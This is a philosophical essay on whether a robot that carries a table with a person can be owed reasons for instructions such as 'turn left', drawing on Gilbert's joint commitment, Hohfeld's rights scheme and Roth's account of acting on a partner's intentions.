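# Can a robot partner demand reasons for instructions? Standing and obligation in joint tasks

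## Asking for a reason and being owed one

In joint action, two or more participants act together towards a common goal, as when people row a boat or move house. Partners usually expect things of one another, for instance that nobody will leave without a word, or that whoever changes the plan can say why. Philosophers disagree about where these expectations come from and when partners owe it to one another to meet them. The disagreement now extends to robots that lift, carry and take spoken instructions. Such a robot might carry out an instruction, ask for the reason, or refuse. Could the person who gave the instruction ever owe the robot a reason, or is a robot something that people operate and owe nothing?

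A person and a robot are carrying a table through an office building, one at each end. Where two corridors meet, the person says "turn left". The scene has three variants.

In the missing-reason case, the robot has no information for or against going left. The person has a reason (the table belongs in a room on that side) but has not given it.

In the blocked-corridor case, the robot's sensors have detected a stack of crates across the left corridor. The person has not seen them.

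In the energy case, both partners work for the building's manager, who wants the furniture moved using as little battery charge as possible, and the route to the left is longer. This variant adapts an example from the philosopher Guido Löhr's *Robot rights in joint action* (2022). In his version, a man out walking tells his robot companion to speed up, although he could just as well slow down, and although the third party they both work for wants them to go as fast as possible while saving as much energy as possible.

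An answer to "why left?" would serve a different purpose in each case. When the reason is missing, it would give the robot information it lacks. When the corridor is blocked, the person lacks information, and the robot would do better to say "there are crates in the way" than to ask a question. In the energy case, the person and the robot may both have all the facts about the building, but the instruction seems to go against the terms on which they are working. "Why left?" is then closer to a challenge, and it starts to sound natural to say that the robot is owed a reason.

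### What might lie behind "why left?"

Suppose the robot's loudspeaker produces the words "Why left?" in all three cases. Those words are compatible with at least four different situations, and much of the argument about robots depends on distinguishing between them.

The robot may output a question simply because its program calculates that a reply would make the next few movements more reliable. A printer also displays "Which tray?" because the answer is useful. A user who walks away without answering gets no printout but has not wronged anyone.

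The robot may instead make a request, which gives the hearer a reason to do something but leaves the decision with the hearer. Mossé, in *How Requests Create Reasons*, finds this puzzling because people seem to create reasons at will for others over whom they have no authority. *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* holds that the hearer's discretion is what distinguishes requests from commands and demands. If a human carrier asks "could you tell me why?" and her colleague shrugs, she may think him rude, but she cannot complain that he withheld something she was entitled to. Even whether a robot can make requests, or only produce sentences that look like them, is open to dispute.

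Having standing to demand an answer is stronger than merely being able to ask for one. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Margaret Gilbert (2022) gives the example of Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta is then in a position to demand an explanation, rebuke him, and insist that he start walking again. A bystander is not obviously in that position. Gilbert calls this position standing and treats it as a kind of authority. On her account, saying that Marta has standing to demand that José keep walking is another way of saying that he owes it to her, that he has an obligation to her not to stop, and that she has a right against him that he continue.

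An armed robber can utter a demand without having the standing to make it. Sreenivasan (2019), reviewing Gilbert's *Rights and Demands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on her account an authoritative command creates a right against its addressee, while an authoritative demand presupposes that the speaker already has one. So if a robot has standing to demand an answer to "why left?", something already in place between it and the person must make the answer due, and the robot cannot create that obligation by asking firmly.

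Even if the robot has standing to demand a reason, it may not be justified, all things considered, in doing so. Gilbert separates these two questions. Marta has standing the moment José stops, but perhaps she should first ask whether anything is wrong. Gilbert also holds that partners in a wrongful act keep their standing to make demands of each other, although they should neither make nor meet those demands. Conversely, *Mind the Economy/Justice 161*, a column in Il Sole 24 Ore, observes that someone may be morally justified in shouting "You must stop that!" at a stranger without having any right to demand it as something owed.

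When a robot and a person carry a table together, whether the robot should interrupt is a separate question from whether it is owed a reason. If the person is halfway down a staircase with most of the weight, even a partner with full standing to demand a reason would be wrong to halt and press for one. If the person is about to step backwards into an open lift shaft, the robot should shout "stop!" regardless of what anyone owes it.

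Suppose engineers find that tables arrive sooner and with fewer dents when robots ask for reasons and people give them. That would be a good argument for building robots that ask, but it would not settle whether a person who declines to answer owed the robot a reason.

### Claims, privileges and directed obligations

"The robot has a right to ask why" can mean two quite different things, and the standard way of telling them apart comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist. Let φ stand for any action. The definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives them, are:

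- A has a privilege to φ ⇔ A has no duty not to φ.
- A has a claim that B φ ⇔ B has a duty to A to φ.

A person has a privilege to do something when no duty forbids it, so anyone who finds a shell on the beach has a privilege to pick it up. A claim concerns what somebody else must do. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them.

If A has a claim against B, B's corresponding duty is a directed obligation. B owes it to A in particular and wrongs A by failing to fulfill it. In *Rights and Demands*, a reply to the philosopher Frances Kamm, Gilbert (2025) quotes Hohfeld's example. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty toward X to stay off it.

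Many duties lack such a direction. Löhr's example is the duty not to torture puppies, which he thinks he may have without owing it to anyone in particular. Nascimento (2025), in *On the normative impact of demanding, a hohfeldian interpretation*, discusses the duty to be charitable to the poor that some moral and religious systems place on the rich. The poor may ask or beg for charity, but he doubts that many who accept the duty would say that the poor can demand it as a creditor demands payment. A duty can therefore concern someone, and even benefit them, without being owed to them in this sense. A rule that people should explain their instructions to robots, adopted because it keeps the work safe, might impose a duty of this sort.

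Hohfeld's distinction between privileges and claims resolves much of the apparent disagreement about the corridor case. Almost everyone can grant that the robot has a privilege to ask "why left?", because that means only that it has no duty to keep quiet. By this definition, anything without duties has privileges, even a wheelbarrow. The privilege doesn't settle whether the person must reply. For that, the robot would need a claim to a reply, which means the person would have a directed obligation to the robot to give one.

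Philosophers disagree about what turns a plain duty into a directed one. Gilbert reports that most theorists of rights start with a plain duty and add a factor, such as that performing it serves the right-holder's interests, that the right-holder can enforce or waive it, or that it responds to the right-holder's moral status. She rejects this approach and takes "a duty to you" to mean just that you have standing to demand the action. The choice among these theories often makes no difference for an ordinary adult, who has interests, can waive what others owe her, and has moral status. But a robot might be able to release its partner from an obligation while having no interests for the obligation to serve, so theories with the same implications for people can have opposite implications for the robot.

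Sreenivasan objects to Gilbert's equation of standing with being owed. When he was a toddler in Germany, strangers in the park would correct his mother on how she was bringing up her children. They evidently thought they had standing to demand that she do her duty. Sreenivasan argues that even if they were right, she did not owe that duty *to them*. The same distinction applies in the energy case. If the manager authorised the robot to query any detour that uses extra charge, the person would have to answer the robot but would owe the answer to the manager. The robot would have authority to ask on the manager's behalf, but it would still lack the standing at issue in the dispute about robot partners, which is a participant's standing to make a demand that the addressee owes it to *that participant* to answer.

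### Joint action, and what standing leaves out

The philosopher John Searle argues that acting together differs from acting side by side in the participants' intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells his example. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each runs to the shelter in the middle. In a second version, the same people make exactly the same movements as members of a dance company performing a piece. Only the dancers act together, because each intends to run as part of something that *we* are doing. The people escaping the rain may take care not to collide, but each would run to the shelter whatever the others did.

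Two removers carrying one table down a corridor resemble the dancers, because neither can turn left alone, while two carrying separate boxes resemble the picnickers. It is harder to say which pair the person and the robot resemble. If having a goal takes only a control program that steers towards a result, the robot shares the goal of getting the table to its room. If it takes the kind of intention Searle describes, whether the robot shares the goal is very much an open question. Löhr thinks his argument doesn't depend on the answer, and he offers "proto cooperation" to readers who doubt that people and robots can act jointly in the full sense.

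Standing in a joint action is more modest than legal or moral standing. In law, a party with standing may bring a case before a court. In ethics, standing often means moral status, that is, whether a being matters for its own sake. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) is about the moral and legal status of social robots. Löhr sets both kinds of status aside and discusses what partners are entitled to expect of each other, such as turning up on time, giving notice before leaving, or keeping to the rules of chess. These entitlements need no court or other separate authority to enforce them, and having them does not give someone a right to vote or a right not to be sold.

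Having moral status does not by itself give someone standing to demand reasons in a joint task. A baby in a sling has full moral status, but the parent carrying it does not owe it an explanation of the route. Philosophers disagree about whether a partner could have standing in the task without having any moral status.

### Who instructs whom

An instruction, such as "Turn left", is meant to settle what the hearer does. "Left is usually quicker" is advice, which the hearer weighs along with everything else. Asking an adviser for reasons is an ordinary part of weighing the advice, but asking for reasons after an instruction can leave undecided what the instruction was meant to settle.

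The robot can also give the person instructions. If the person is walking backwards and the robot has the cameras, the robot may well tell the person to turn left, and the person then wonders why.

Two duties are at issue in either direction. Whoever gives the instruction may have a duty to justify it by supplying the reason, and whoever receives it may have a duty to accept it by acting without the reason. These duties are separate, so a hearer who must comply could still be owed a reason. Hohfeld's scheme helps to show why. Besides claims and privileges, he recognised powers, which are abilities to change what someone's duties are. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck exercises a power, and the midshipman now has a duty that he did not have before. He would have that duty whether the navy required captains to explain their orders on request, afterwards, or never. So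 the person with the table might be entitled to have the robot turn at once and still owe it the reason once the table is down. It is also possible that the person owes the robot no reason but the robot ought not to turn, for example because the corridor is full of crates.

### Tools, and the rival answers

On the ordinary view, these questions do not arise for a robot, because a robot is a tool, something that a person operates and to which nobody owes anything. Strasser and Wilby (2023) reject this view in *The AI-Stance*. They trace it to a sharp division between people's intentional action and machines' mere behaviour, which makes every interaction with a machine tool use. Löhr accepts the view for simple robots. If someone tells such a robot to speed up, it does so, and the speaker has made no mistake by leaving out the reason.

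People can have duties concerning a tool without owing them to the tool. According to Löhr, someone who abandons a borrowed robot on a mountain path owes the company that lent it an explanation, as well as the robot's return in one piece. On the ordinary view, every obligation around the table is of this kind. "Why left?" in the missing-reason case is a prompt for input, the report of crates works like a warning light, and if anyone is owed an explanation for the wasted charge, it is the manager.

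The rivals to this view differ over what, if anything, could make the robot itself a party to whom something is owed:

- Strasser and Wilby place some dealings with machines between tool use and full social interaction, as a minimal kind of joint action in which the human and the machine meet different conditions.
- Löhr argues that "cooperobs", imagined robots without consciousness that can assess criticism, set conditions for cooperating and refuse, would hold claims on their partners.
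- Stephen Darwall, in *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting*, ties valid demands to authority and to the possibility of addressing them to those whom they bind.
- Michael Bratman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, builds joint action out of the partners' individual intentions and plans, and explains the obligations that often accompany it by a general moral principle about expectations that people deliberately create in others.
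- Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, holds that people who act together must be able to act directly on one another's intentions, much as each acts on his or her own.
- Gilbert derives standing from joint commitment, a commitment that the partners create together and that none of them can cancel alone, so that on her account the robot's standing would depend on whether it can be a party to one.

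## Joint commitment as the source of standing

In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) treated walks like Marta and José's as a model for social life in general. On her account, Marta has standing to demand that José keep walking because the two of them have a joint commitment.

Besides Marta's demand, the account has to explain why partners can't always leave when they like. Suppose José keeps walking but announces "I'm going back home". Gilbert thinks Marta may well feel that he is out of line, because he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert contrasts them with Patty and Fred, who run into each other on Fifth Avenue and walk along talking for as long as it suits them both. When Patty says "I'm stopping here", Fred has no complaint, because they were walking together on the understanding that either could stop. So partners need each other's agreement to leave unless they share an understanding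 that either may leave freely.

Marta and José can also share a goal that neither of them wants to reach. Marta may plan to start a quarrel about halfway there so that they give up, and José may plan to complain about his knee for the same purpose. They are still walking to the bank together. Gilbert therefore holds that their collective goal cannot consist of their personal goals.

### From readiness to standing

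By Gilbert's definition, two people have a collective goal if and only if they are jointly committed to endorse that goal as a body. Endorsing a goal "as a body" means, roughly, that together they behave as a single endorser of the goal would. They act together if and only if each acts in light of their joint commitment, to help fulfil it.

The commitment begins when Marta says "shall we walk to the bank?" and José says "yes, let's". Each has openly expressed a personal readiness to be committed with the other, under common knowledge (roughly, each knows that the other is ready, and knows that the other knows it). In what Gilbert calls the basic case, this is necessary and sufficient for a joint commitment. Neither has to promise anything further, or even want to reach the bank.

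The exchange binds the two of them as one. Other things being equal, they ought to get to the bank, even if José no longer feels like going. Each also has an individual commitment to do his or her part, which lasts only as long as the joint one. If José had decided to go by himself, he could have dropped the plan whenever he liked. But he and Marta made this commitment together, so neither can cancel it without the other unless they have a special understanding.

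For Gilbert, the fact that two people are under a common constraint does not by itself establish that they owe it to each other to conform, or that either has the standing to demand it. To make the connection, she develops the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand an action with standing is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Marta is a co-author of the commitment because she and José together determined how both of them ought to behave, so she is in a position to call him to order when he stops.

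This is the weakest step in the argument. Co-authoring a requirement is not enough to give someone standing to demand compliance. A member of parliament who votes for a speed limit helps determine how motorists ought to drive, but no motorist owes it to her personally to slow down. Marta and José, by contrast, bound themselves and each other by a single act, and neither can withdraw alone, so it is plausible that he answers to her. Still, Gilbert relies here on the intuition that parties to a joint commitment have standing, and on how much the idea explains. Bratman denies that acting together inherently creates such obligations.

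### Why the standing is not moral

The "ought" in a joint commitment is not the moral "ought". Partners in wrongdoing keep their standing because each of them still helped to determine what the others are to do. Gilbert goes further in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), where she claims that joint commitments create genuine obligations even when someone enters them under coercion. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this "perhaps her most startling claim".

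Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (2022), a reply to Bratman, uses an example to argue that morality is not a reliable substitute for joint commitment. A buyer, Dee, wants human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. One firm offers creatures built to Bratman's design, each with an intention that persists as long as the other's does. Dee worries that one of them will change its mind and leave. The firm can add a moral sense but cannot guarantee the results, since a creature that read Ayn Rand might conclude that it was free to quit whenever it liked. Dee instead buys a rival firm's creatures, which understand joint commitment and can make one. Each knows that it cannot cancel the commitment alone and that it owes its fellows its share of the carrying.

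Gilbert wrote the story, and it favors her view. A defender of Bratman could reply that a creature able to disregard morality might disregard its joint commitments just as easily. The story is better evidence for the narrower point that one can describe partners who owe each other their contributions without first settling what morality requires of them.

If one of the creatures falls behind and a hand with the table would get it going again, the others should help before they use their standing to rebuke it. Gilbert adds that they also owe one another this help. Moral ideas can then come in from outside the joint commitment. In her example, five people return from a stag hunt and one of them does not get a large piece of the meat. He may sense that this is unfair, but fairness is not part of the joint commitment to hunt.

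On Gilbert's account, standing comes from a joint commitment and is not a moral status. A robot therefore has to qualify only as a party to the commitment, not as a moral being, before anyone can owe it reasons for an instruction.

### What follows for instructions

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* does not discuss instructions, so most of what follows is inference from two remarks Gilbert makes.

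A joint commitment to a goal leaves the means open and gives the parties a framework for negotiating them. If two carriers have agreed only to get a table to its room, neither has a right to direct the other, so "Turn left" is a proposal. But if left is the only way to the room, either carrier can demand the turn, because refusing it would mean abandoning what they set out to do.

Gilbert's second remark concerns what she calls non-basic cases, in which people may openly express their readiness to be jointly committed, within certain limits, by some process, such as the decisions of one of them. To apply this to the carriers, suppose they start with "you call the turns". When the caller then says "left", both become jointly committed to turning left, and the carrier who hears the word has helped create that commitment by expressing readiness beforehand. The right to direct therefore comes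 from the directed party's own earlier readiness and reaches only as far as the limits they set. Here it covers left and right at the corners, but not an instruction such as "carry it by yourself for a while".

Within those limits, the directed carrier must turn even if it has not heard the reason, and it cannot refuse merely because it would rather go right. Other considerations can still override this obligation, because a joint commitment settles what the parties ought to do only if all else is equal.

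In Gilbert's example, Marta can demand an explanation because José has stopped walking, which looks like a breach. Gilbert does not say that she could demand one if he were still walking as agreed. A caller who calls a turn is doing what the carriers agreed she would do, so she does not owe her robot partner a reason unless the turn looks like a departure from the goal or from the limits of her role. The robot may still ask for one, since nothing forbids the question.

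Patty and Fred arranged their walk so that they were free to stop, and two carriers could likewise agree that whoever calls the turns also explains them. If nobody calls the turns, the carrier who wants to go left needs the other's agreement, and the other can refuse to give it until she explains why. This is only a bargaining position, because the first carrier wrongs nobody if she chooses to go right rather than explain herself.

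### Whether a robot could be a party

Being manufactured does not in itself rule out making joint commitments. In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert imagines a world whose inhabitants regularly make joint commitments, and allows that they may have come to do so through evolution or manufacture. But she stipulates that Dee's creatures are human-like and understand joint commitment, so she assumes the capacity that is in doubt for robots.

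In Gilbert's example, Dee decides which joint commitments her creatures enter, but they are still parties to those commitments and owe it to one another to carry the table. Gilbert does not say that Dee owes them anything, and nothing in the account suggests that she does, because she is not carrying the table with them. Someone who programs a robot and only watches it work is in Dee's position, but a person carrying the table with the robot may not be.

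Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, discuss the "But robots can't commit!" objection. Commitments are supposed to hold against tempting alternatives, but it is unclear how a robot could resist the option that its program values most. If its makers program it to value whatever it has committed itself to, it seems to carry on because of the program and not because of the commitment.

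The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. A person whose parents brought her up to keep her word also keeps it partly because of how she was formed, and nobody infers that her promises are idle. A better test is what happens when the commitment changes. If the robot puts the table down once its partner releases it, and otherwise keeps carrying past a free charging point, then the commitment is making a difference to what it does. (Hakli, in a talk at the Collective Intentionality Conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), denies on other grounds that robots are proper subjects of commitments, namely that they lack the autonomy of persons.)

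Without answering the objection, Michael and Salice ask how to produce a *sense* of commitment, which requires much less than a commitment in the strict sense. A strict commitment, they say, exists when one agent has assured another that she will do something, and the other has acknowledged the assurance under common knowledge. A sense of commitment exists when one partner has a goal that depends on the other's contribution and so expects that contribution, or when the other feels moved to contribute because she believes that her partner expects it.

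In one example, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together on a balcony every afternoon without ever having agreed to. One day Polly doesn't appear. She will probably feel that she owes Pam more of an explanation after three years than after three weeks, and more still if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there. A person can feel similarly obliged to a dog that expects a game of fetch. A man whose phone battery dies just when he needs the address of a party may be angry at the phone, as if it had betrayed him.

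The phone example suggests limits to what this research can establish. Michael and Salice suggest six ways to strengthen the sense of commitment between people and robots: a robot could look after its reputation, have internal states that function like guilt, make eye contact, move in ways its partner can easily predict, divide the work so that each step depends on the last, and adapt when its partner needs support. Any of these might make people more patient with robots or more willing to rely on them, but none would show that a person owes the robot anything. Michael and Salice say they have not addressed whether robots can *really* commit themselves.

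*Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction* (Salice and Michael 2017) considers five problems that roboticists could meet in implementing commitments, and argues for possible solutions. In the same volume, *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, Hakli and Seibt summarise the position. Full-blown commitments between people and robots might be impossible, they write, but robots that lead people to act *as if* commitments were in force might bring much of the same benefit, such as predictable action and closer engagement. This again addresses the engineer's problem, but people can treat a robot as if they owed it a reason without actually owing it one.

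### Belonging to a group with a robot

The last part of the chapter discusses joint commitments proper. These involve a group, and Salice and Michael ask what it would take for people to identify with a group that includes a robot. *Being one of us* (Salice and Miyazono 2019) describes group identification, a term from social psychology, as a mental process that leads someone to think of herself as a member of a group.

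There is some evidence that people hold back from joint commitment with robots. *The Credibility Problem in Human Robot Interaction* describes people as lacking some of the pro-social motives toward robots that they show toward one another. In *Spatiotemporal Coordination Supports a Sense of Commitment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Vignolo, Sciutti and colleagues varied how closely a robot coordinated with its human partner and found no main effect on people's sense of commitment. Closer coordination was associated with a stronger sense of commitment in most participants, but not in those who were least inclined from the start to feel close to the robot.

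The attitudes that Salice and Michael worry about can prevent a robot from having standing by keeping people from ever making a joint commitment with it. Gilbert does not require a feeling of belonging for joint commitment. She treats the sense of togetherness as something people experience when they act on a joint commitment, so a carrier who feels no bond with the robot could still be committed with it. But she does require *each* party to openly express readiness to be committed with the other, and someone who regards the robot as equipment may never do this. If that person says "turn left" and expresses only a readiness to use the machine, no joint commitment exists, however sophisticated the robot is.

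### Does expressing readiness take a mind?

Whether a robot can enter a joint commitment depends on what counts as expressing readiness. If a public signal is enough, robots are already close to qualifying. Rackham, a robot guide that worked at the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005, kept track of its own commitment to a tour, whether the visitor knew about that commitment, and whether the visitor had agreed in turn. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) sketched a more capable guide, which had not yet been built. It would say "please follow me", check that the visitor was following, stop and look back if he was not, and then go over to ask whether everything was all right. If it went too fast and heard "wait for me!", it would apologise and slow down.

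Fernandez Castro and colleagues want such a robot to handle expectations that lead people to reproach someone who doesn't meet them. If you expect a friend to order a beer because she always does, you may merely be surprised when she doesn't, but if you expect a friend to give up his subway seat to an older person, you may reproach him when he stays put. When the guide stops and looks back, this is meant to work like the reproach.

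The argument that a signal suffices for joint commitment draws on Gilbert's own example. José privately intends to sabotage the walk, but he is still committed because of what he openly expressed to Marta. If his private aims make no difference, perhaps a party could be committed without having any private mental states.

That goes too far. José is insincere about the bank, but he understands that he is entering a commitment with Marta, which is why he needs a ruse to get out of it. Gilbert describes the making of a joint commitment as a broadly psychological process, and the parties express their personal readiness. A loudspeaker that plays "I'm ready when you are" at the foot of a staircase expresses at most the readiness of whoever installed it. Coerced commitments are not a counterexample, because people who agree under threat have few options but still express their own agreement.

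So readiness takes more than a signal, but Gilbert does not mention consciousness in her definitions. A robot might have an internal state that keeps it at the task when other priorities conflict with it, that it gives up only with its partner's agreement, and that depends on its registering the same readiness in the partner. A signal that reported this state would express something. It is hard to say whether the state would amount to *understanding* the commitment, as Dee's creatures do. A reader who thinks that all understanding is conscious will say no, but needs an argument from outside the theory of joint commitment.

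### The verdict on the table

The first case is a robot that only carries out spoken commands. It has no readiness to express, and the person at the other end of the table has expressed none towards it. The two have no joint commitment, so on Gilbert's account the person does not owe the robot a reason in any variant of the corridor scene.

Suppose the robot has the internal state just described, and assume for the sake of argument that this is enough. Before lifting, the person says "let's get this to its room on as little charge as we can, and I'll call the turns", and the robot agrees. In the missing-reason case, the robot should turn left. It may ask why, but the person does not owe it an answer.

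When crates block the corridor, the robot can simply say that it cannot go that way. Gilbert observes that people who are unable to go on usually say so without asking for agreement, and that the fitting reply is then a plain acknowledgement. If partners owe each other the help their commitment calls for, the robot also owes it to the person to mention the crates.

In the energy case, by contrast, a longer route looks like a departure from the goal that the person and the robot set, much as José's stopping did. The robot is then in Marta's position and can demand an explanation. The person owes it to the robot itself, even if she also owes one to the manager. If she has none, the robot can insist on the shorter route.

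## Acting on a partner's instruction without knowing the reason

Suppose two people carrying something together have agreed that one of them calls the turns. On Gilbert's account, their joint commitment makes the call binding. She says less about what goes on in the other carrier's mind when he hears "left" and turns. He may have considered the call and decided to follow it. Roth thinks the carrier can also act directly on his partner's decision without making one of his own, and Roth uses this possibility to explain how partners become committed to each other. If Roth is right, what a robot partner is owed depends on whether it can act on a partner's decision in this way or can only decide for itself whether to follow the instruction.

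### Taking over a decision

People also act on their own earlier decisions all the time without deciding again. Someone decides on Monday to go for a bike ride on Friday, and on Friday she gets on the bike. If she had to decide again on Friday, Monday's decision would have settled nothing. Roth calls deciding again "re-issuing" the intention, and he thinks acting on an earlier intention doesn't normally require it.

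Now suppose that Ben intends Ana to do the shopping. On the view Roth calls individualism, Ana can act on Ben's intention only by re-issuing it, perhaps for reasons that Ben would reject. Roth thinks instead that communication can pass an intention from one person to another, much as memory preserves one person's intention from Monday to Friday, and that Ana can then act on Ben's intention directly. She still has to learn of it, and she does intend to go shopping, since she is settled on going and plans accordingly. But Ben made the decision, so if someone asks Ana what the trip is for, she may soon have to refer them to him.

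Roth needs this idea to explain complaints like Marta's when José stops walking. In his example, Bob strides ahead of Sue on a walk and she objects. Her objection is part of the walk, just as muttering "no, this goes there" is part of putting a shelf together. Roth says Bob has a "contralateral commitment" to Sue. He prefers this term to Gilbert's "obligation", partly because he thinks a partner with a good enough reason can sometimes withdraw without permission.

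Bob's own intention to walk with Sue can't explain this commitment. Someone who privately intends to give Mark ten dollars and then keeps the money has let himself down, but not Mark. Making Bob's intention conditional on Sue's doesn't explain the commitment either, since someone who intends to cycle if it is sunny owes nothing to the weather. But if Bob is acting on *Sue's* intention, he lets her down when he abandons it.

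Roth therefore proposes that A has a contralateral commitment to B to do something if and only if:

1. B has the authority to settle whether A does it, A has a matching entitlement to B's intention as a conclusion about what to do, and B exercises the authority by intending A to do it.
2. B communicates this intention to A.
3. Nothing blocks, supersedes, suspends or nullifies B's authority, so A is in a position to act on the intention directly.

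These conditions explain why Bob answers to Sue if she was the one who said "let's go for a walk". Roth uses the entitlement in the first condition to explain Sue's commitment to Bob. Bob is acting intentionally, so he must be acting for some reason, and here the reasons are Sue's, which he need not know. He is relying on her conclusion that they should walk together. If she then dawdles so far behind that they can't, she undermines that conclusion and lets him down. Roth compares her to someone who resolves to do something tomorrow and meanwhile, through sloppiness, ensures that it will fail.

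A robot's claim to a reason would have to come from this second commitment, because it is the one the person giving the instruction has to the recipient.

This doesn't make Sue Bob's boss, because in many joint actions each partner has the authority to settle what both will do, and who speaks first is a matter of chance. Roth calls this mutual authority. Two partners can both have it even if their plans conflict, just as one person can plan a campus meeting for Friday and later plan to spend that Friday at the beach. She has to reconcile the two plans, and it would be bizarre for her to say that one of them was never hers. Similarly, if Bob's plan clashes with Sue's, he can't work around hers as though she had no say. Roth also accepts that one partner can lead throughout while the other still genuinely participates, which is the more likely arrangement between a person and a robot.

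### Where the authority comes from

Roth thinks that Sue's authority can sometimes be explained by Bob's having agreed to it, which is the natural explanation and which he calls the assent model, but he doubts that it covers every case. For example, a stranger at the scene of an accident tells a woman to call an ambulance, and she does. She had no chance to accept his authority beforehand. If she accepts it only after hearing the order, she is likely to be judging the order itself and so making the decision herself.

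Agreement may give the instructor a right to direct the follower, but it gives him no grounds for relying on her conclusions, so he also needs some judgment that she is competent. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, adds that a follower who has merely consented would "just be doing your bidding". Consent doesn't require taking part, since a patient can consent to an operation and do nothing in it.

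Roth sketches an alternative in which nobody has to grant this authority. People have authority over their own later actions because they live through time and make plans, not because they consented to it. Similarly, he suggests, they may have limited authority over some of their partners' actions because they are social creatures who constantly deal with one another. A follower can then rely on a partner by default and has to consider her competence only if something casts doubt on it.

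This fits the accident better than the assent model does, but it is less helpful for a robot, because an appeal to human social nature doesn't obviously cover a machine. Engineers can make a robot tend to act on what people tell it, but Roth says explicitly that he is not describing a tendency. He wants to know when one party has the authority to settle what the other does. The assent model looks more promising, since a robot could accept direction from certain people on certain matters and keep track of who is competent, though it would still have to be the kind of thing that can assent. Roth also concedes that when trust has broken down badly enough, it may be wise to refuse other people's intentions by default. A robot in a public corridor, where any passer-by can shout an instruction, may be closer to that situation than two friends on a walk are.

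Whatever its source, the authority is limited. In Roth's example, one friend lets the other choose where they eat, perhaps because it is her birthday, and she picks an Indian restaurant. He can revise or reject the plan if he learns that the restaurant is closed for a private party, or that she ignored his interests when she chose it. Both friends are therefore responsible for noticing when the plan has gone wrong, even though only one of them made it.

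### The driver and the navigator

Roth (2017), in *Entitlement to Reasons for Action*, looks more closely at the follower's reasons. Two people are driving to a conference downtown. The navigator says "turn left" and the driver turns. She said it because a left turn leads to Dunedin, then High Street, then downtown. The driver doesn't know the route, but Roth holds that he is still turning left *in order to* get to High Street.

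This sounds odd because people usually, though not always, have in mind the reasons for which they act. Suppose a man decides to move his sofa to make way for a new fridge, but is daydreaming by the time he pushes it. He is still moving it to make way for the fridge, and that reason determines whether he has moved it far enough. Roth calls the man's relation to this reason "entitlement", meaning that the reason can explain what he is doing although he doesn't have it in mind. Roth argues that the driver can have the same relation to the navigator's reason. If the driver mishears her and turns right, he may be blameless, but he has failed at what he was doing, because High Street isn't that way.

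Sometimes the driver turns left simply because she told him to. He may have noticed that he ignores directions from women and be trying to stop. Usually, though, a driver thinks about what an instruction is meant to achieve. If the car seems to be heading north, he may ask whether downtown wasn't to the south. A driver who only wanted to comply would have no reason to ask yet, since he already knows how to turn left. Roth thinks it would take something like elite military training to narrow a person's outlook to compliance alone.

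Roth argues that the navigator's reliability normally serves to answer doubts about whether the driver should rely on her reasons. If somebody asks "are you sure about this?", he can say that she is good at directions. But her reliability and his wish to get downtown don't explain the point of turning left. If they did, he would be treating her as a "reliable black box", an instrument for producing directions instead of someone he was acting with. What she was thinking would have no direct bearing on what he was doing. A passenger dozing in the back can properly think of her that way, because he isn't taking part.

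A driver who wants to get downtown, and who regards the navigator as reliable but fallible, would also speak up when the signs pointed the other way, just as people question a satnav when its directions are clearly wrong. So the driver's questions show that he cares about the destination, but not that he is acting for the navigator's reason. The misheard instruction is better evidence, because there the route she had in mind determines whether he succeeded. But Roth acknowledges that some people would say only that *the two of them* are turning left to reach High Street. Roth also argues that drivers have this entitlement, but offers no theory of what it consists in.

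### Reasons the driver does not share

The navigator may have a second reason for choosing High Street. Her ex sits outside a café there, and she would enjoy tormenting him by being seen with the driver. The driver would never knowingly act for that purpose, and Roth thinks it plainly doesn't explain why he is turning left. The route gets them downtown, which they both want, but only she wants to upset her ex.

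Roth is less sure about a milder case and leaves it open. The navigator is going on to a game, which the driver doesn't know about, and he is going to a museum. Getting her to the game isn't a means to getting downtown, but it might affect which part of downtown they should head for, so perhaps he is entitled to that reason too.

A driver can also lose his entitlement because of what he knows. Suppose he knows that High Street is closed and the navigator doesn't. If it hasn't occurred to him that she is taking them that way, he has made an ordinary slip, like someone who goes to the fridge for a beer, forgetting that there is none left. He can still be turning left to take High Street, though that is now a bad reason. But if he remembers the closure, could easily see where they are heading, and turns anyway, it no longer makes sense to say that he is turning left to get downtown by High Street.

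Similarly, if a robot detects the crates in the corridor and knows that the person wants to get the table through, but turns left anyway, it is no longer acting for her reason. On this account, complete obedience is a sign that the robot is not sharing in what she is doing.

### A robot in the driver's seat

Suppose a robot is driving and a person is navigating. On an easy route, a robot that only converts "turn left" into a movement of the steering wheel will behave the same way as one that keeps track of where the two of them are going and treats the turn as a step on the way.

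The two robots act differently when following an instruction literally would not serve its purpose. If the navigator says "left" just as a sign for downtown appears on the right, the first robot turns left and the second asks whether she meant right. If the left turn leads into a diversion, the first robot has done what it was told, while the second still has a problem to solve. The difference is clearest after the navigator explains herself. Once she has said "so we can get on High Street", the second robot can take the next turn without being told, or warn her if it learns that the street is closed. For Roth, communication allows the navigator's reason to regulate the driver's conduct. A robot gains nothing from asking "why left?" if it can't use the answer.

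A question alone is therefore weak evidence. Software can detect a faulty instruction by matching it against a list of known errors. A robot could also ask only when its estimate of the navigator's accuracy drops below some threshold, and so treat *her* as the black box. A test could pair the robot with a navigator who has never made a mistake and have her direct it away from the signs for downtown. If the robot relies on her record alone, it will turn without asking why.

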